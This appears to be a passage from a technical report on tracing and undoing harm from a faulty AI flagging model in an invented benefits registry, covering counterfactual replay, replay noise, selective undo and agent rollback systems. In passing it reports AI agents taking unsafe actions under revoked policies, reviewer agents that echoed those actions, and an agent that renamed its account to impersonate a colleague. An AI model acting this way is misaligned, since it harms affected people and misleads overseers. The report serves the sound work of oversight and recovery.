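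The day 20 summary for claimant 48,213 came from the flag, so the agency removes the flag from the summary's stored prompt, has the summary model write a new summary, and runs the day 31 payments query on it. If the new summary no longer contains "address unconfirmed", the query does not suspend the payment.

Replaying a decision without its flag shows whether the flag changed the result, but not whether the suspension was wrong. Some of the flags are true, and a suspension that depends on a true flag may be justified. The agency doesn't know which flags are false, so it makes sense to replay every decision without its flag first, then recheck the addresses of the people whose results change. Where the model failed to raise a flag it should have, the agency has to add the flag and replay the decision.

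### What the agency must have saved

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists what a record must contain before anyone can test which step of an AI system caused an outcome. The table applies the main requirements to the invented registry.

| What to save | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and which output each step used | To rerun everything that came after the flag |
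| The decision rule and its version | To avoid testing a rule that the agency introduced later |
| Every input as the system read it, including data from outside | To change only the flag |
| The model's version and settings, and the hardware and software that ran it | To separate the effect of the flag from the effect of an upgrade |
| The source of each random choice | To repeat the same choices |
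| A list of the tools that act on the outside world | To avoid sending a second letter or payment |

Outside data is easy to overlook. If the payments system checked a bank's records on day 31 and the agency checks them again on day 95, the account may have closed in the meantime. The replay would then compare two different situations.

Saving the source of randomness takes almost no extra work when engineers are designing the system, but Mahale warns that they cannot add it afterwards. Each random choice should depend only on the decision, the step and the replay number. If it also depends on how many choices came before, removing the flag can change all the later choices. No provider has yet tried to meet the full list of requirements.

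The law does not guarantee that these records exist. Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has given people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role, but the Act's logging duties have not yet begun. Even under those duties, Mahale notes, the minimum retention period for logs is six months, compared with ten years for providers' technical documentation.

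### Changes that would have happened anyway

Suppose the agency replays all 2,600 decisions without the flags, and 410 of them (15.8 percent) differ from the originals. The flags did not necessarily cause all 410 changes, because the summary model may write something different each time it runs.

To measure this replay noise, the agency runs the same decisions again with the flags left in. Suppose 52 of them, or 2 percent, still differ from the original. Subtracting these from the 410 changes leaves roughly 358 due to the flags. Nobody can tell which 358 they are, because a change due to chance looks the same as one due to a flag. The total is also an estimate, because another run with the flags left in might give 45 changes or 60, and chance will have hidden a few changes due to the flags, probably about seven.

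The run with the flags left in must repeat the same steps as the run without them. If the agency reran only the payments query, which gives the same answer every time, it would find no noise and attribute all 410 changes to the flags. Mahale recommends not reporting any effect smaller than the measured noise. For example, if only 2 percent of licence renewals changed without the flags, the agency would have no evidence that the flags had affected renewals.

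Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), does not remove the noise. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may diverge. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

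Software that always adds in the same order solves this problem. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested it on models solving maths problems. Matteson stopped each solution at a word where the model had almost chosen another, continued several times from each of the two words, and compared how often the answers were right. With ordinary software, two identical reruns gave different estimates of whether a word had helped, hurt or made no difference in 9 to 23 percent of cases. With the fixed-order software, the estimates always matched. An agency that runs its own model could use such software, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to use it.

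Matteson also found that noise did little harm to averages but made it hard to pick out individual words. When two identical reruns each produced a list of the words with the largest effects, as few as 63 percent of the listed words appeared on both lists for one model. The agency has the same difficulty picking out individual decisions among its 410. It also needs to correct its total, because random changes in decisions mostly add to the count, whereas random errors in Matteson's estimates tend to cancel out.

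Noise can be much greater than 2 percent. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, replayed 220 cases in which AI agents had accepted a false claim that someone was travelling. Asked again with nothing removed, the agents repeated the false answer only 58 percent of the time. Removing selected messages reduced this to 2 percent. The removals therefore lowered the rate by 56 percentage points, but a comparison with only the original answers, which were all false, would put the fall at 98.

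### Repeated runs and review by hand

If a system can give different answers to the same input, the agency has to compare the probability of the decision with and without the flag, as it would for the wording of a summary. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in probability to define a party's causal contribution to a harm, but calls it a theoretical anchor that no one can observe directly. The table shows some possible results for four suspensions, each replayed ten times with the flag and ten times without it.

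| Suspended with the flag | Suspended without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The flag caused the suspension |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | The flag made suspension more likely |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | The result depends on chance, with no sign that the flag mattered |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The original suspension was a rare result |

In the second row, more runs would give better estimates of the two probabilities but would not show whether the flag decided that claimant's case. If the true chance of suspension is 100 percent with the flag and 60 percent without it, and the flag never makes suspension less likely, there is a 40 percent chance that it did. The last row shows why the agency needs both sets of runs. If it ran only the ten replays without the flag, all ten would differ from the original, which would seem to prove that the flag was to blame.

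The number of runs needed depends on the system. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often the result from fewer runs of a small Llama model matched the result from five. A single run matched 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Three runs at temperature 1 matched 94.8 percent of the time.

Such an average can come from a few very unstable cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict 7.9 percent of the time when it judged the same material repeatedly at temperature zero. The changes came from only 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them it changed its verdict half the time. The agency's 52 changes could similarly come from about 100 decisions that are close to a coin toss. More runs would identify those decisions but not the right answers.

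In this example, the agency should review all 410 by hand. At five minutes each, that takes about 34 hours, compared with about 220 for all 2,600. Including the changes due to chance adds only about four hours. Those cases deserve a review anyway, because a suspension is hard to defend if it disappears when the same system reads the same evidence again. Repeated runs would be more useful if the list had 40,000 cases or each review took a day. The agency should also check a sample of the 2,190 decisions that did not change, since the faulty output will have affected some of them too.

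### Chance in the later steps

Several recent experiments replay AI agents' runs to find which step caused a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns the rest and checks whether the run now succeeds. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) removes something the agent made up and checks whether the agent now reaches the correct answer.

When an agent continues from an edited step, it also makes all its later choices again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows that this can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter, because restarting there gives the agent another chance at the step that decided the outcome. Shah therefore reruns the agent many times from each step and looks for the last step where choosing again changes how often the run ends badly. This method found the decisive step in a simple, artificial three-step model. The tests used imitation tools, so they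 did not cover actions with real consequences.

Mahale instead repeats the original random choices in the later steps. In an artificial four-step chain, an irrelevant step and the decisive one had exactly the same measured effect when the later choices were redrawn. Repeating the original choices reduced the irrelevant step's effect to zero. However, in about one run in ten, the decisive step's effect was also exactly zero, because its direct influence on the outcome and its influence through a later step cancelled out.

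Something similar could happen in the registry. A flag might push a case towards suspension and also prompt a clerk to call the claimant, who then clears up the problem. The payment continues, as it would have without the flag. The claimant does not need a correction, but the agency would be wrong to conclude that the flag had no effect on its systems.

### Two faults that hide each other

In the earlier example, claimant 10,442's payment stays suspended without the address flag, because the warning about a closed bank account is enough on its own. If a second faulty model wrote the bank warning, a team that removes only that warning will find the payment still suspended because of the address flag. Each model's team would then report that its model had done no harm.

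Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, provide definitions that deal with this. A row is a counterfactual cause of a query result if removing that row alone makes the result disappear. It is an actual cause if it becomes a counterfactual cause once certain other rows are gone. Those other rows are a contingency set, written Γ. The row's responsibility depends on the size of the smallest such set:

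responsibility = 1 / (1 + min |Γ|)

Before applying this, the agency has to choose which rows are possible causes and which it takes as given.

| Claimant | Rows the agency treats as possible causes | Smallest contingency set | Responsibility of the address flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77,305 | Address flag | Empty | 1 |
| 10,442 | Address flag and bank warning | Bank warning | 1/2 |
| 10,442 | Address flag only | None exists | 0 |

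If the bank warning is reliable, the last row applies, and the suspension would have gone ahead whatever the flagging model did. If both warnings are suspect, the agency has to remove them together. Before clearing a decision, it should therefore check whether any other faulty system wrote to the same records.

Meliou and colleagues use a query for the genres of films by directors named Burton to illustrate why lineage alone is not enough. The results included Music and Musical, which seemed odd for Tim Burton, and the lineage of those two genres contained 137 rows. For Musical, the top-ranked causes were one film, *Sweeney Todd*, and three directors named Burton, so the query had evidently mixed up different people. For queries that filter and match rows, a database can find the causes quickly, but calculating how responsible each cause is can be impractical for some queries on large databases.

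Responsibility scores can add up to more than 1, so they don't divide the blame among causes. If a suspension required both warnings, removing either would prevent it, so each would have a responsibility of 1. Shah instead divides the credit with Shapley values, which average the difference each step makes across all combinations of the other steps. In a test where a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, the steps received 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to their true joint effect of 0.91.

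Chidichimo measured how badly removing one message at a time can mislead. In artificial conversations where either of two messages was enough to make an AI agent break a rule, the agent broke it 99 percent of the time. Removing the more influential message reduced this only to 81 percent, while removing the group that Chidichimo's method selected reduced it to 7 percent. With three interchangeable messages, removing just one had no measurable effect.

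This pattern was also common when agents wrote their own messages, where 61 percent of the 485 violations Chidichimo could analyse had interchangeable causes. The share could be very different in a benefits registry, but systems that copy and summarise one another's records are likely to produce many repeated warnings. Removing messages also disrupted good decisions. In recorded games of *Among Us*, where players vote out hidden impostors, it cut correct votes against a particular impostor from 92 to 54 percent. A changed result on replay therefore doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong.

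### Decisions that change later data

An early decision can also create evidence for a later one. Suppose claimant 77,305 falls behind on rent after the suspension. The housing association reports the arrears on day 60, and the renewals system refuses a licence on day 75 because of them. If the agency replays the refusal without the flag but leaves the arrears in place, the result will not change, even though there might have been no arrears without the flag.

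The agency cannot simply delete the arrears, because the claimant might have missed the rent anyway. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) addresses a similar problem for AI agents that control equipment. Its method repeats the model's random choices exactly, but uses a simulation to estimate how the surroundings would have responded to a different action. No agency has a simulation that can reliably predict whether a particular tenant would have paid the rent.

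The agency can still replay decisions in date order and carry each changed result forward. If the replay removes the suspension on day 31, the agency should replay every later decision using a record without it. Where a decision affected later ones by changing events in someone's life, a caseworker has to ask what happened and look at evidence such as bank statements. The licence refusal may not be among the 2,600 decisions, because the housing association's report might not mention the suspension, so the agency should also look at later decisions about everyone whose earlier result changed.

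### Retracted medical trials

Medical researchers have done a replay on this scale with real data. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched for later work that cited any of 1,330 retracted trials. They found 847 systematic reviews that had used data from these trials. The reviews contained 4,095 meta-analyses (estimates that combine the results of several trials) suitable for recalculation.

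The researchers first repeated each calculation with the retracted trials left in, and reproduced the published result for 3,902 meta-analyses (95.3 percent). They could not reproduce the other 193, often because the reviews had not fully reported their data or methods, and left them out. They then removed the retracted trials from the 3,902 and recalculated each result.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
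|---|---|
| The direction of the effect changed | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these changed | 20.6% |
| Both changed | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

These percentages account for the many meta-analyses that shared a trial or a review. All of the meta-analyses had used a retracted trial, but about four in five kept both the direction and the significance of their results. Results based on fewer trials were more likely to change. One comparison of two nausea drugs had favoured one of them based on 19 trials. Only three trials remained after the retractions, and they showed no clear difference.

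Xu and colleagues could recalculate the meta-analyses because each one is a fixed calculation with published inputs. They then found 157 clinical guideline documents that had used evidence from 68 reviews with substantially changed results. They could not recalculate the guidelines, because a committee weighs many kinds of evidence when it writes one. One guideline in their examples cited an affected review but did not use the result that had changed. The faulty results may or may not have influenced each of the 157 documents, and the committees would have to consider the evidence again to determine which recommendations would have been different.

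## Undoing the affected changes

Counterfactual replay gave the benefits agency a list of 410 decisions that come out differently without the flags. Withdrawing the flags stops the systems from acting on them again, but it doesn't restore payments that were already suspended. To undo the decisions, the agency can return the whole registry to an earlier saved state, reverse only the changes that depended on the flags, or take new actions that offset the old ones.

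| Method | What it needs from the lineage | What it destroys | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot restore | The date when the fault began | All valid work since the snapshot | The fault is old, or its effects have left the registry |
| Selective undo | A complete forward trace, the order of events and earlier versions of each record | Valid decisions that the trace wrongly includes | A link is missing, or the agency cannot rerun a step |
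| Compensating action | A list of the payments, letters and other effects of each decision | Nothing in the records | Nothing can offset the effect, or the new action goes wrong |

### Restoring the whole registry

A snapshot restore replaces everything in the registry with an earlier copy. It needs little lineage, because the agency only has to know when the fault began. The model may have raised false flags from its first day, so the agency would have to restore the copy from day 0. This would remove all 2,000 flags, the summaries that repeat them and the 410 changed decisions. It would also discard the other 299,590 decisions from those 90 days, along with every new claim, bank account correction and clerk's note.

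A more recent snapshot would not help much. If the model raised its flags at an even rate, the copy from day 45 contains about 1,000 of them, and restoring it would still discard half of the 90 days' work. A restore makes more sense when someone notices a fault quickly. Restoring the day 0 copy on day 2 would discard only about 6,700 decisions, which the payments and renewals systems could make again.

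Restoring an old copy does not bring back money that has left the agency. The copy from day 0 contains no record of later payments, so the payments system might make them all again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that under current restore methods an AI agent can also repeat completed actions, including payments. Software usually prevents this by giving each payment a key and rejecting a second request with the same key. But if the software computes the key from the request, and a model writes the request differently the second time, the keys may not match. The agency should build the key from the claim number and the payment date, which stay the same.

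The agency could also restore the day 0 copy and rerun all 90 days without the flags. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) points out two problems with this approach. Rerunning a week of work may take another week, and some results will change for reasons unrelated to the fault. If the 2 percent replay noise from the agency's test applied to all 300,000 decisions, about 6,000 would change by chance, nearly 15 times the 410 on the list.

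### Following dependencies between transactions

Selective undo starts from the faulty output and reverses only what depended on it. Databases group reads and writes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. One transaction depends on another if it read something the other wrote. In *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002), Ammann, Jajodia and Liu used these dependencies to work out which later transactions an attack had affected.

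If the agency relies on dependencies alone, it can undo too much. The suspension of claimant 48,213's benefit on day 31 depends on the summary that mentions the flag. If the renewals system read the same summary, her licence renewal on day 45 depends on it too. Reversing everything that depends on the flag would restart her benefit but also cancel her licence, even though the flag made no difference to the renewal. Across the registry, the agency would reverse all 2,600 decisions under possible influence, including the 2,190 that did not change on replay.

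*Rewriting histories* (Liu, Ammann and Jajodia, 2000) reduces these losses by reordering the history of past transactions. Valid transactions that the attack did not affect move to the beginning, where the database can keep them. The malicious transactions and the valid ones they affected follow, and further techniques rescue some of the affected ones. This preserves more work than a method that only follows dependencies.

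### Rerunning only the affected steps

Another way to avoid undoing too much is to rerun each dependent step and see whether it changes. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, do this with Retro, a system that repairs a single Linux computer after a break-in. During normal use, Retro saves periodic copies of the computer's files and logs what each program reads and writes. After an attack, an administrator identifies the action that started it, and Retro works forward from there:

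1. It restores the files that the unwanted action changed, and replaces that action with one that does nothing.
2. It finds later actions that read those files, and checks whether the parts they used are now different.
3. If those parts are the same, it leaves the later action alone. If they differ, it restores whatever the action wrote and runs it again with the corrected input.
4. It repeats the check for anything that the new run changed.

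In the registry, this procedure would combine counterfactual replay with undoing changes. It would cancel claimant 48,213's suspension as soon as the rerun gave a different result. It would also rerun her licence renewal, get the same result and stop there, so she would keep her licence.

Retro repaired the damage from all ten attacks in the researchers' tests. Six repairs needed no help from the user, two needed only confirmation that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two required the user to redo some work by hand. Checking whether inputs had really changed greatly reduced the amount of repair. After one attacker changed the administrator's password, Retro repaired one process and four files with the check, compared with 430 processes and 274 files without it.

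Taser, an older system, treated everything downstream of an attack as tainted, much like the cautious labels on a language model's output. Kim and colleagues report that Taser wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files. Configuring it to ignore some kinds of link reduced these errors but made it miss parts of attacks.

Rerunning a step can also change details that should stay the same. In one test, an attacker created a user account before the administrator created one for a legitimate user, Alice. With the attacker's account gone, the computer would have given Alice a different user number, and Retro would have had to rerun her entire session. The researchers made the account-creation command try her original number first. The benefits agency would also have to keep its original claim and payment numbers, because claimants have them on their letters.

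Retro can undo changes only as far back as its logs and saved copies go. On a website for submitting conference papers, it produced about 4 GB of logs a day and slowed the site by 35 percent when Retro and the site shared one processor core.

### Repair while people keep working

Chandra and colleagues extended the method to web applications with a system called Warp. A web application is closer to a registry, because many people share one database and a fault may affect only a few of them. The administrator supplies a corrected version of the program and does not have to find the attack. Warp uses the corrected version to rerun the past requests that the error could have affected. If a request runs as it did before, Warp leaves its results alone. Otherwise, it rolls back the database rows involved and reruns whatever depended on them.

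The researchers tested Warp on a wiki, a website whose users edit its pages. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Users | Page visits rerun | Repair time | Processor time for the original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored in a page | 100 | 14 of 1,007 | 17 seconds | 179 seconds |
| Malicious code stored in a page | 5,000 | 32 of 50,007 | 57 seconds | 8,842 seconds |
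| Victims tricked into editing under the attacker's account | 100 | 1,005 of 1,005 | 1,645 seconds | 175 seconds |

When a fault touched only a few records, repair time depended mainly on the number of affected actions, not on the total amount of work. It also depended on when the fault occurred. In a test of another attack, Warp reran 258 database queries when the victims came at the end and 1,800 when they came at the start, because more of the later work had used the changed rows. The agency's flags from the first weeks will probably take the most effort to undo.

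In the last row of the table, Warp had to rerun everything, which took more than nine times as long as the original work. Chandra and colleagues attribute much of the delay to unoptimised software. Even with faster software, selective undo has little advantage when nearly everything depends on the fault. Label creep among the summaries could put the registry in that position.

People could keep using the wiki during a repair, although it handled 24 to 30 percent fewer page visits per second than when Warp was only recording. This is a major advantage for a benefits agency, which can't stop paying people while it corrects 410 decisions.

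Some past actions no longer make sense after a repair. If an attacker created a page and a user then edited it, Warp cannot repeat the edit once the page is gone. It marks the edit as a conflict and prompts the user to resolve it at the next login. Four users had such conflicts across the six scenarios in the main test. In the registry, the clerk who removed the flag on day 26 would have nothing to remove after the repair. That conflict is harmless, but if she also added a note about her call with the claimant, the agency should keep the note.

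Warp also repeats what users originally typed, this time on the corrected page, which assumes they would have typed the same thing without the fault. But if a caseworker wrote "address unconfirmed" only because she had read a false summary, repeating her keystrokes would put the error back. Someone has to review such notes individually.

Warp records the results of unpredictable operations, such as choosing a random number, and reuses them in the rerun. The agency cannot reuse a language model's old summary if it repeats a false flag, and a new one will probably differ in many small ways. A word-for-word comparison would treat every decision based on the summary as affected. It is better to compare only what the next step uses. The payments query looks for the words "address unconfirmed", so it needs to run again only if those words have appeared or disappeared.

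If the developer supplies a corrected address checker and the agency kept the old inputs, the agency can repeat every check from the 90 days. The results would show which flags were wrong and whom the flagging model missed. Any errors in the new checker would carry over into the repair, so the agency should test it on known addresses first.

Warp cannot undo the disclosure of private data, though its log can help identify the people affected. Warp also repairs only one application. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, by Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, describes a system for several services to address this limit.

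### Offsetting what the agency cannot erase

The agency can remove a suspension from its database, but it cannot go back and pay a claimant on time. It can only take a compensating action, such as paying her the missed money now. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed a systematic way to do this in databases while working on a different problem. A long transaction, such as booking several flights while a customer considers each one, can lock records that other people need. They proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, called a saga, and giving each one a compensating transaction.

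Let *T*₁ to *T*ₙ be the steps and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ₋₁ the compensating transactions for all but the last. The database either completes every step or, if the saga stops after step *j*, runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

A compensating transaction offsets the effect of a step without necessarily restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, a saga adds one, and other customers add six more. To cancel its reservation, the saga has to subtract one from 47. Writing back the old value of 40 would also erase the other six.

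A benefits agency has to do the same with money. Suppose claimant 48,213 receives €150 a week and missed ten payments between day 31 and day 95. The missed payments total €1,500, but if a caseworker sent her a €300 emergency payment on day 50, the agency owes her €1,200. It can work this out only if its records link the emergency payment to the suspension.

Undoing the changes in reverse order also matters. Suppose the agency suspended a payment on day 31 and then, on day 40, began deducting an alleged overpayment from the claimant's other benefits. If it pays the arrears before it cancels the deductions, the system may deduct from the arrears too. The agency should therefore stop and refund the deductions before it restarts the suspended benefit.

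A saga records a compensating program for each completed step, along with the details the program will need. The payments system could similarly store the amount, the payment number and any letter number with every suspension. The compensating program would also have to keep working, since a fault may be discovered long after the developers have left.

Microsoft warns that compensating transactions may also fail and leave a system inconsistent. According to arc42's *saga pattern*, software should retry a failed transaction and call a human operator if it keeps failing. Retrying is safe only if a repeated request has no further effect. Otherwise, the claimant may receive her arrears twice. A delayed charge may also arrive after its refund. Similarly, in the registry, a suspension could still be waiting in a queue when the agency restarts the payment.

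arc42 also warns against placing an irreversible action, such as a payout or an email, before steps that might still fail. The payments system could apply this by waiting a few days between recording a suspension and putting it into effect. During that time, the agency could cancel a faulty suspension in the database without owing anyone money.

Sagas only partly fit the agency's problem. They handle a process that fails before it finishes, but the suspensions all finished normally. Garcia-Molina and Salem's design also lets other sagas see partial results, so another system may act on a step's result before the step's compensation runs. The saga keeps no list of what read those results, so the agency still needs a forward trace to find what else it has to offset.

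### Recovery systems for AI agents

Several recent systems apply selective undo or compensation to the work of AI agents. Salas tested whether MATRIX, which records the policies and facts behind each task, could limit the work an agent has to repeat. In an invented case about approving a supplier, an agent had completed six tasks when a new privacy policy changed what evidence one of them required. MATRIX followed its dependency links and repeated only that task. A comparison system without such links repeated all six as a precaution. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison system repeated 18, and both complied with the new policy every time.

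That ratio follows from the design of the test. The change affected one task in six, so any system with correct links would have avoided five-sixths of the work. Salas wrote the case himself, and both systems received notice of the change, whereas the benefits agency took 95 days to discover its fault. The test also does not show what happens when a link is missing, in which case MATRIX would leave in place an outdated task that a full rerun would correct.

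Another of Salas's results is a reason for caution about tests of this kind. A rule for detecting incomplete sets of documents made no errors on his own cases. But it rejected all 30 new sets that separate AI agents had assembled, of which 23 were incomplete and 7 were complete.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent go back when it gets stuck. The system saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the agent makes a decision. The agent can then return to an earlier point of its choice and continue with a summary of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this worked better than continuing, starting again or having another model review each action for safety.

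AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or anything else outside the workspace. It avoids repeating actions from before the restore point by loading their results from a log, but an agent that sent a payment after that point could send it again on the new attempt. The agent also receives the summary of the failed attempt after the restore. If that attempt relied on an incorrect flag, the summary could bring the flag back into the agent's context, so an overseer should trace the summary like any other output.

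Other systems try to reverse effects outside the agent. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), logs each tool an agent uses and pairs it with one that reverses it. For example, it pairs a tool for booking flights with one for cancelling them. If a tool fails, RAC retries it or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the paired tools to undo the logged steps, latest first. In the researchers' tests on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 times as efficient in time and tokens as methods that use a language model to plan the recovery.

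When RAC cannot find a paired tool, it assumes that the original tool had no side effects. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification, and in a benefits agency it could cause serious errors. For example, no tool can unsend a letter, so RAC could report a successful rollback after the letter had gone out. The agency should instead treat an action as irreversible until someone has found a way to reverse it.

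SagaLLM plans a whole task in advance and includes a compensating action for each step. Perera and colleagues criticise it for relying on a language model to choose these actions and fill in their details, because the model could get either wrong. They developed a competing system, but their concern is reasonable, since a refund to the wrong account would be a second fault. STRATUS, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe it in *POLAR*, records an agent's actions in a stack and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep an attempted fix or have a separate agent undo it.

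Restoring an agent's own state is often not enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and estimate that it would have been enough in 35. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Claude annotated the runs. Most were attempts to answer benchmark questions, so the proportions could be quite different in a registry.

In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

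In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or removing it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". They say their collection maps the field but is not a complete census.

AgentRewind, RAC, SagaLLM and STRATUS recover an agent's own task, usually after something has visibly gone wrong. The flagging model's address checks finished without an error, so nothing would have triggered a recovery. By the time the agency found the fault, most of the harm was in decisions other systems had made.

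### Sorting the 410 decisions

The agency has to decide which method suits each decision. Kang and colleagues provide a useful scale in POLAR, a system that checks whether an agent's action is reversible before the agent takes it and sorts actions into five levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example from the invented registry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another action restores the old value | Moving a case to a slower queue |
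| Bounded | The action is reversible while some condition holds | A suspension that takes effect on day 97 |
| Compensable | Another action offsets it, with some loss | Ten missed payments |
| Irreversible | The action uses up something that nobody can restore | Refusing a licence for an event that has since taken place |
| External effect | The action affects something outside the system's control | Telling a landlord that a claimant's address is doubtful |

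Suppose the agency could reverse 250 of the 410 decisions in its database and offset another 120, but could not undo the remaining 40. These figures are upper limits, because the agency will probably leave some of the 410 decisions in place after rechecking addresses and reviewing the cases by hand.

The 250 include cases in the wrong queue and suspensions that have not yet taken effect. The agency should start with those suspensions, because one that takes effect on day 97 is easy to cancel on day 96 but requires a back payment a week later. The software should correct a field only if it still contains what the faulty decision wrote, and otherwise send the case to a clerk. If a clerk moved a case from the slower queue to a specialist on day 70, for example, restoring the value from day 30 would undo her work.

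Each correction should be a new entry that links to the decision it reverses. If a later address check shows that the flag was correct, the agency can find the correction and reconsider it. The original decision should stay in the history, since the claimant may need it for an appeal.

The 120 decisions that need compensation are harder to undo, because a claimant may already have spent her arrears. The agency could restart her regular payments immediately and pay the arrears once it has rechecked her address. It should do this quickly, because if each of the 120 people is missing €150 a week, the total grows by €18,000 every week.

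Money may not cover everything that followed from a missed payment. A claimant may have paid a late fee, which the agency can refund, or borrowed from a relative, which no system recorded. When the agency pays people, it should ask about their losses rather than rely on the trace to find them all.

The agency may still be able to undo parts of the 40 decisions that it cannot undo as a whole. POLAR scores a series of actions by its least reversible step, so a single letter to a landlord gives the whole series a score of zero. That is sensible when deciding whether an agent should go ahead, but afterwards the agency should deal with each effect separately. It can pay the arrears, withdraw the statement about the address and write to the landlord, even if the claimant has already lost her home.

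## Making the correction reach every system that read the record

Correcting the registry does not correct the systems that read it. After the benefits agency withdraws the 2,000 address flags on day 95, the housing association still has its own copy of the registry, and the debt advice office still has its spreadsheet of summaries. A model trained on the old summaries keeps whatever it learned from them. Even a system that reads the registry directly may go on using a flag marked as withdrawn.

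### Agents that act on revoked records

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems that store an AI agent's memories between tasks. The researchers gave each system a revoked policy and the policy that replaced it. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one did not. They then asked an ordinary question, passed the text of the returned records to an agent, and noted whether the agent did what only the old policy allowed. They used nine scenarios and nine language models, with ten trials of each combination.

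None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. They failed in three ways, each of which could happen in a registry.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Equivalent in the invented registry |
|---|---|---|
| The system never records the revocation | cognee, langmem and mem0, when they had to recognise the change from ordinary text | A clerk notes that the address is correct, but the flag stays valid |
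| The system records the revocation but hides it from applications | Zep | The registry marks the flag as withdrawn, but its exports leave out the status |
| The system records and shows the revocation but returns the record anyway | Graphiti, and mem0 with its default filter switched off | The payments query never looks at the status |

The researchers could measure the full effect only for the third failure. Graphiti and the altered mem0 returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1 percent). About half of these trials used mem0 without its normal filter, so the figure doesn't estimate how often systems in everyday use fail. With the filter on, mem0 produced no unsafe actions from the same data, so the outcome can depend heavily on one setting.

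Adding an instruction to disregard outdated policies lowered the rate only to 37.2 percent. The agents received the text of both policies but not their status, so they had to guess which was outdated. Filtering out revoked records at the store, before the agents could read them, lowered the rate to zero.

A provenance check would not have helped, because the organisation itself had written the revoked policy. Shen and colleagues conclude that a system reading a record also has to check whether the record is still valid. The flag on record 48,213 has the same problem, because its label and signature are still correct after day 95. The agency needs provenance to find the flags it should withdraw, but the payments system will keep using those flags unless it checks that they are still valid.

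The filter misses memories that have no revocation mark, which matters for case summaries. In a further experiment on Graphiti, agents that had taken the unsafe action saved their decisions as new, unmarked memories. When the researchers stored these decisions directly, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6 percent of runs, even with the filter on. Graphiti's normal intake process discarded most such memories, which reduced the figure to 7.5 percent.

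When the agency withdraws a flag, any summary that repeats it still counts as valid. The agency therefore also has to withdraw every summary that the forward trace found, or at least mark each one as stale until the summary model has rewritten it.

Asking a second agent to review the decision didn't help much either. The reviewer worked from its own question and did not see the first agent's reasoning, but it searched the same store. In the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it 341 times. With the filter on every agent's searches, no agent chose the unsafe action.

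For stores that hide a record's status, Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares the returned records and withholds the older of two that conflict. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. An early version guessed which record was older from the order of the search results. With one store, it therefore withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0 to 100 percent. Having the registry publish each record's status is much safer than having every reader work it out.

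### Passing repairs from one organisation to the next

A status field stops future use of a flag but does not reopen decisions another organisation has already made. Aire, which Chandra and colleagues presented in 2013, handles this by having each web service repair itself and then send corrections to the services it dealt with.

During normal operation, Aire gives each request and response an identifier, which both sides keep. After a fault, a service repairs its own records much as Warp does, and works out which of its past messages would have been different. It can then send four kinds of repair message.

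| Repair message | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| `replace_response` | An earlier answer was wrong, and this is the correct one | The registry corrects the summary it gave the payments system |
| `delete` | An earlier request should not have happened | The payments system withdraws a suspension notice |
| `replace` | An earlier request should have had different content | The payments system corrects the amount in a notice |
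| `create` | A request should have happened but did not | The payments system adds a payment notice it should have sent |

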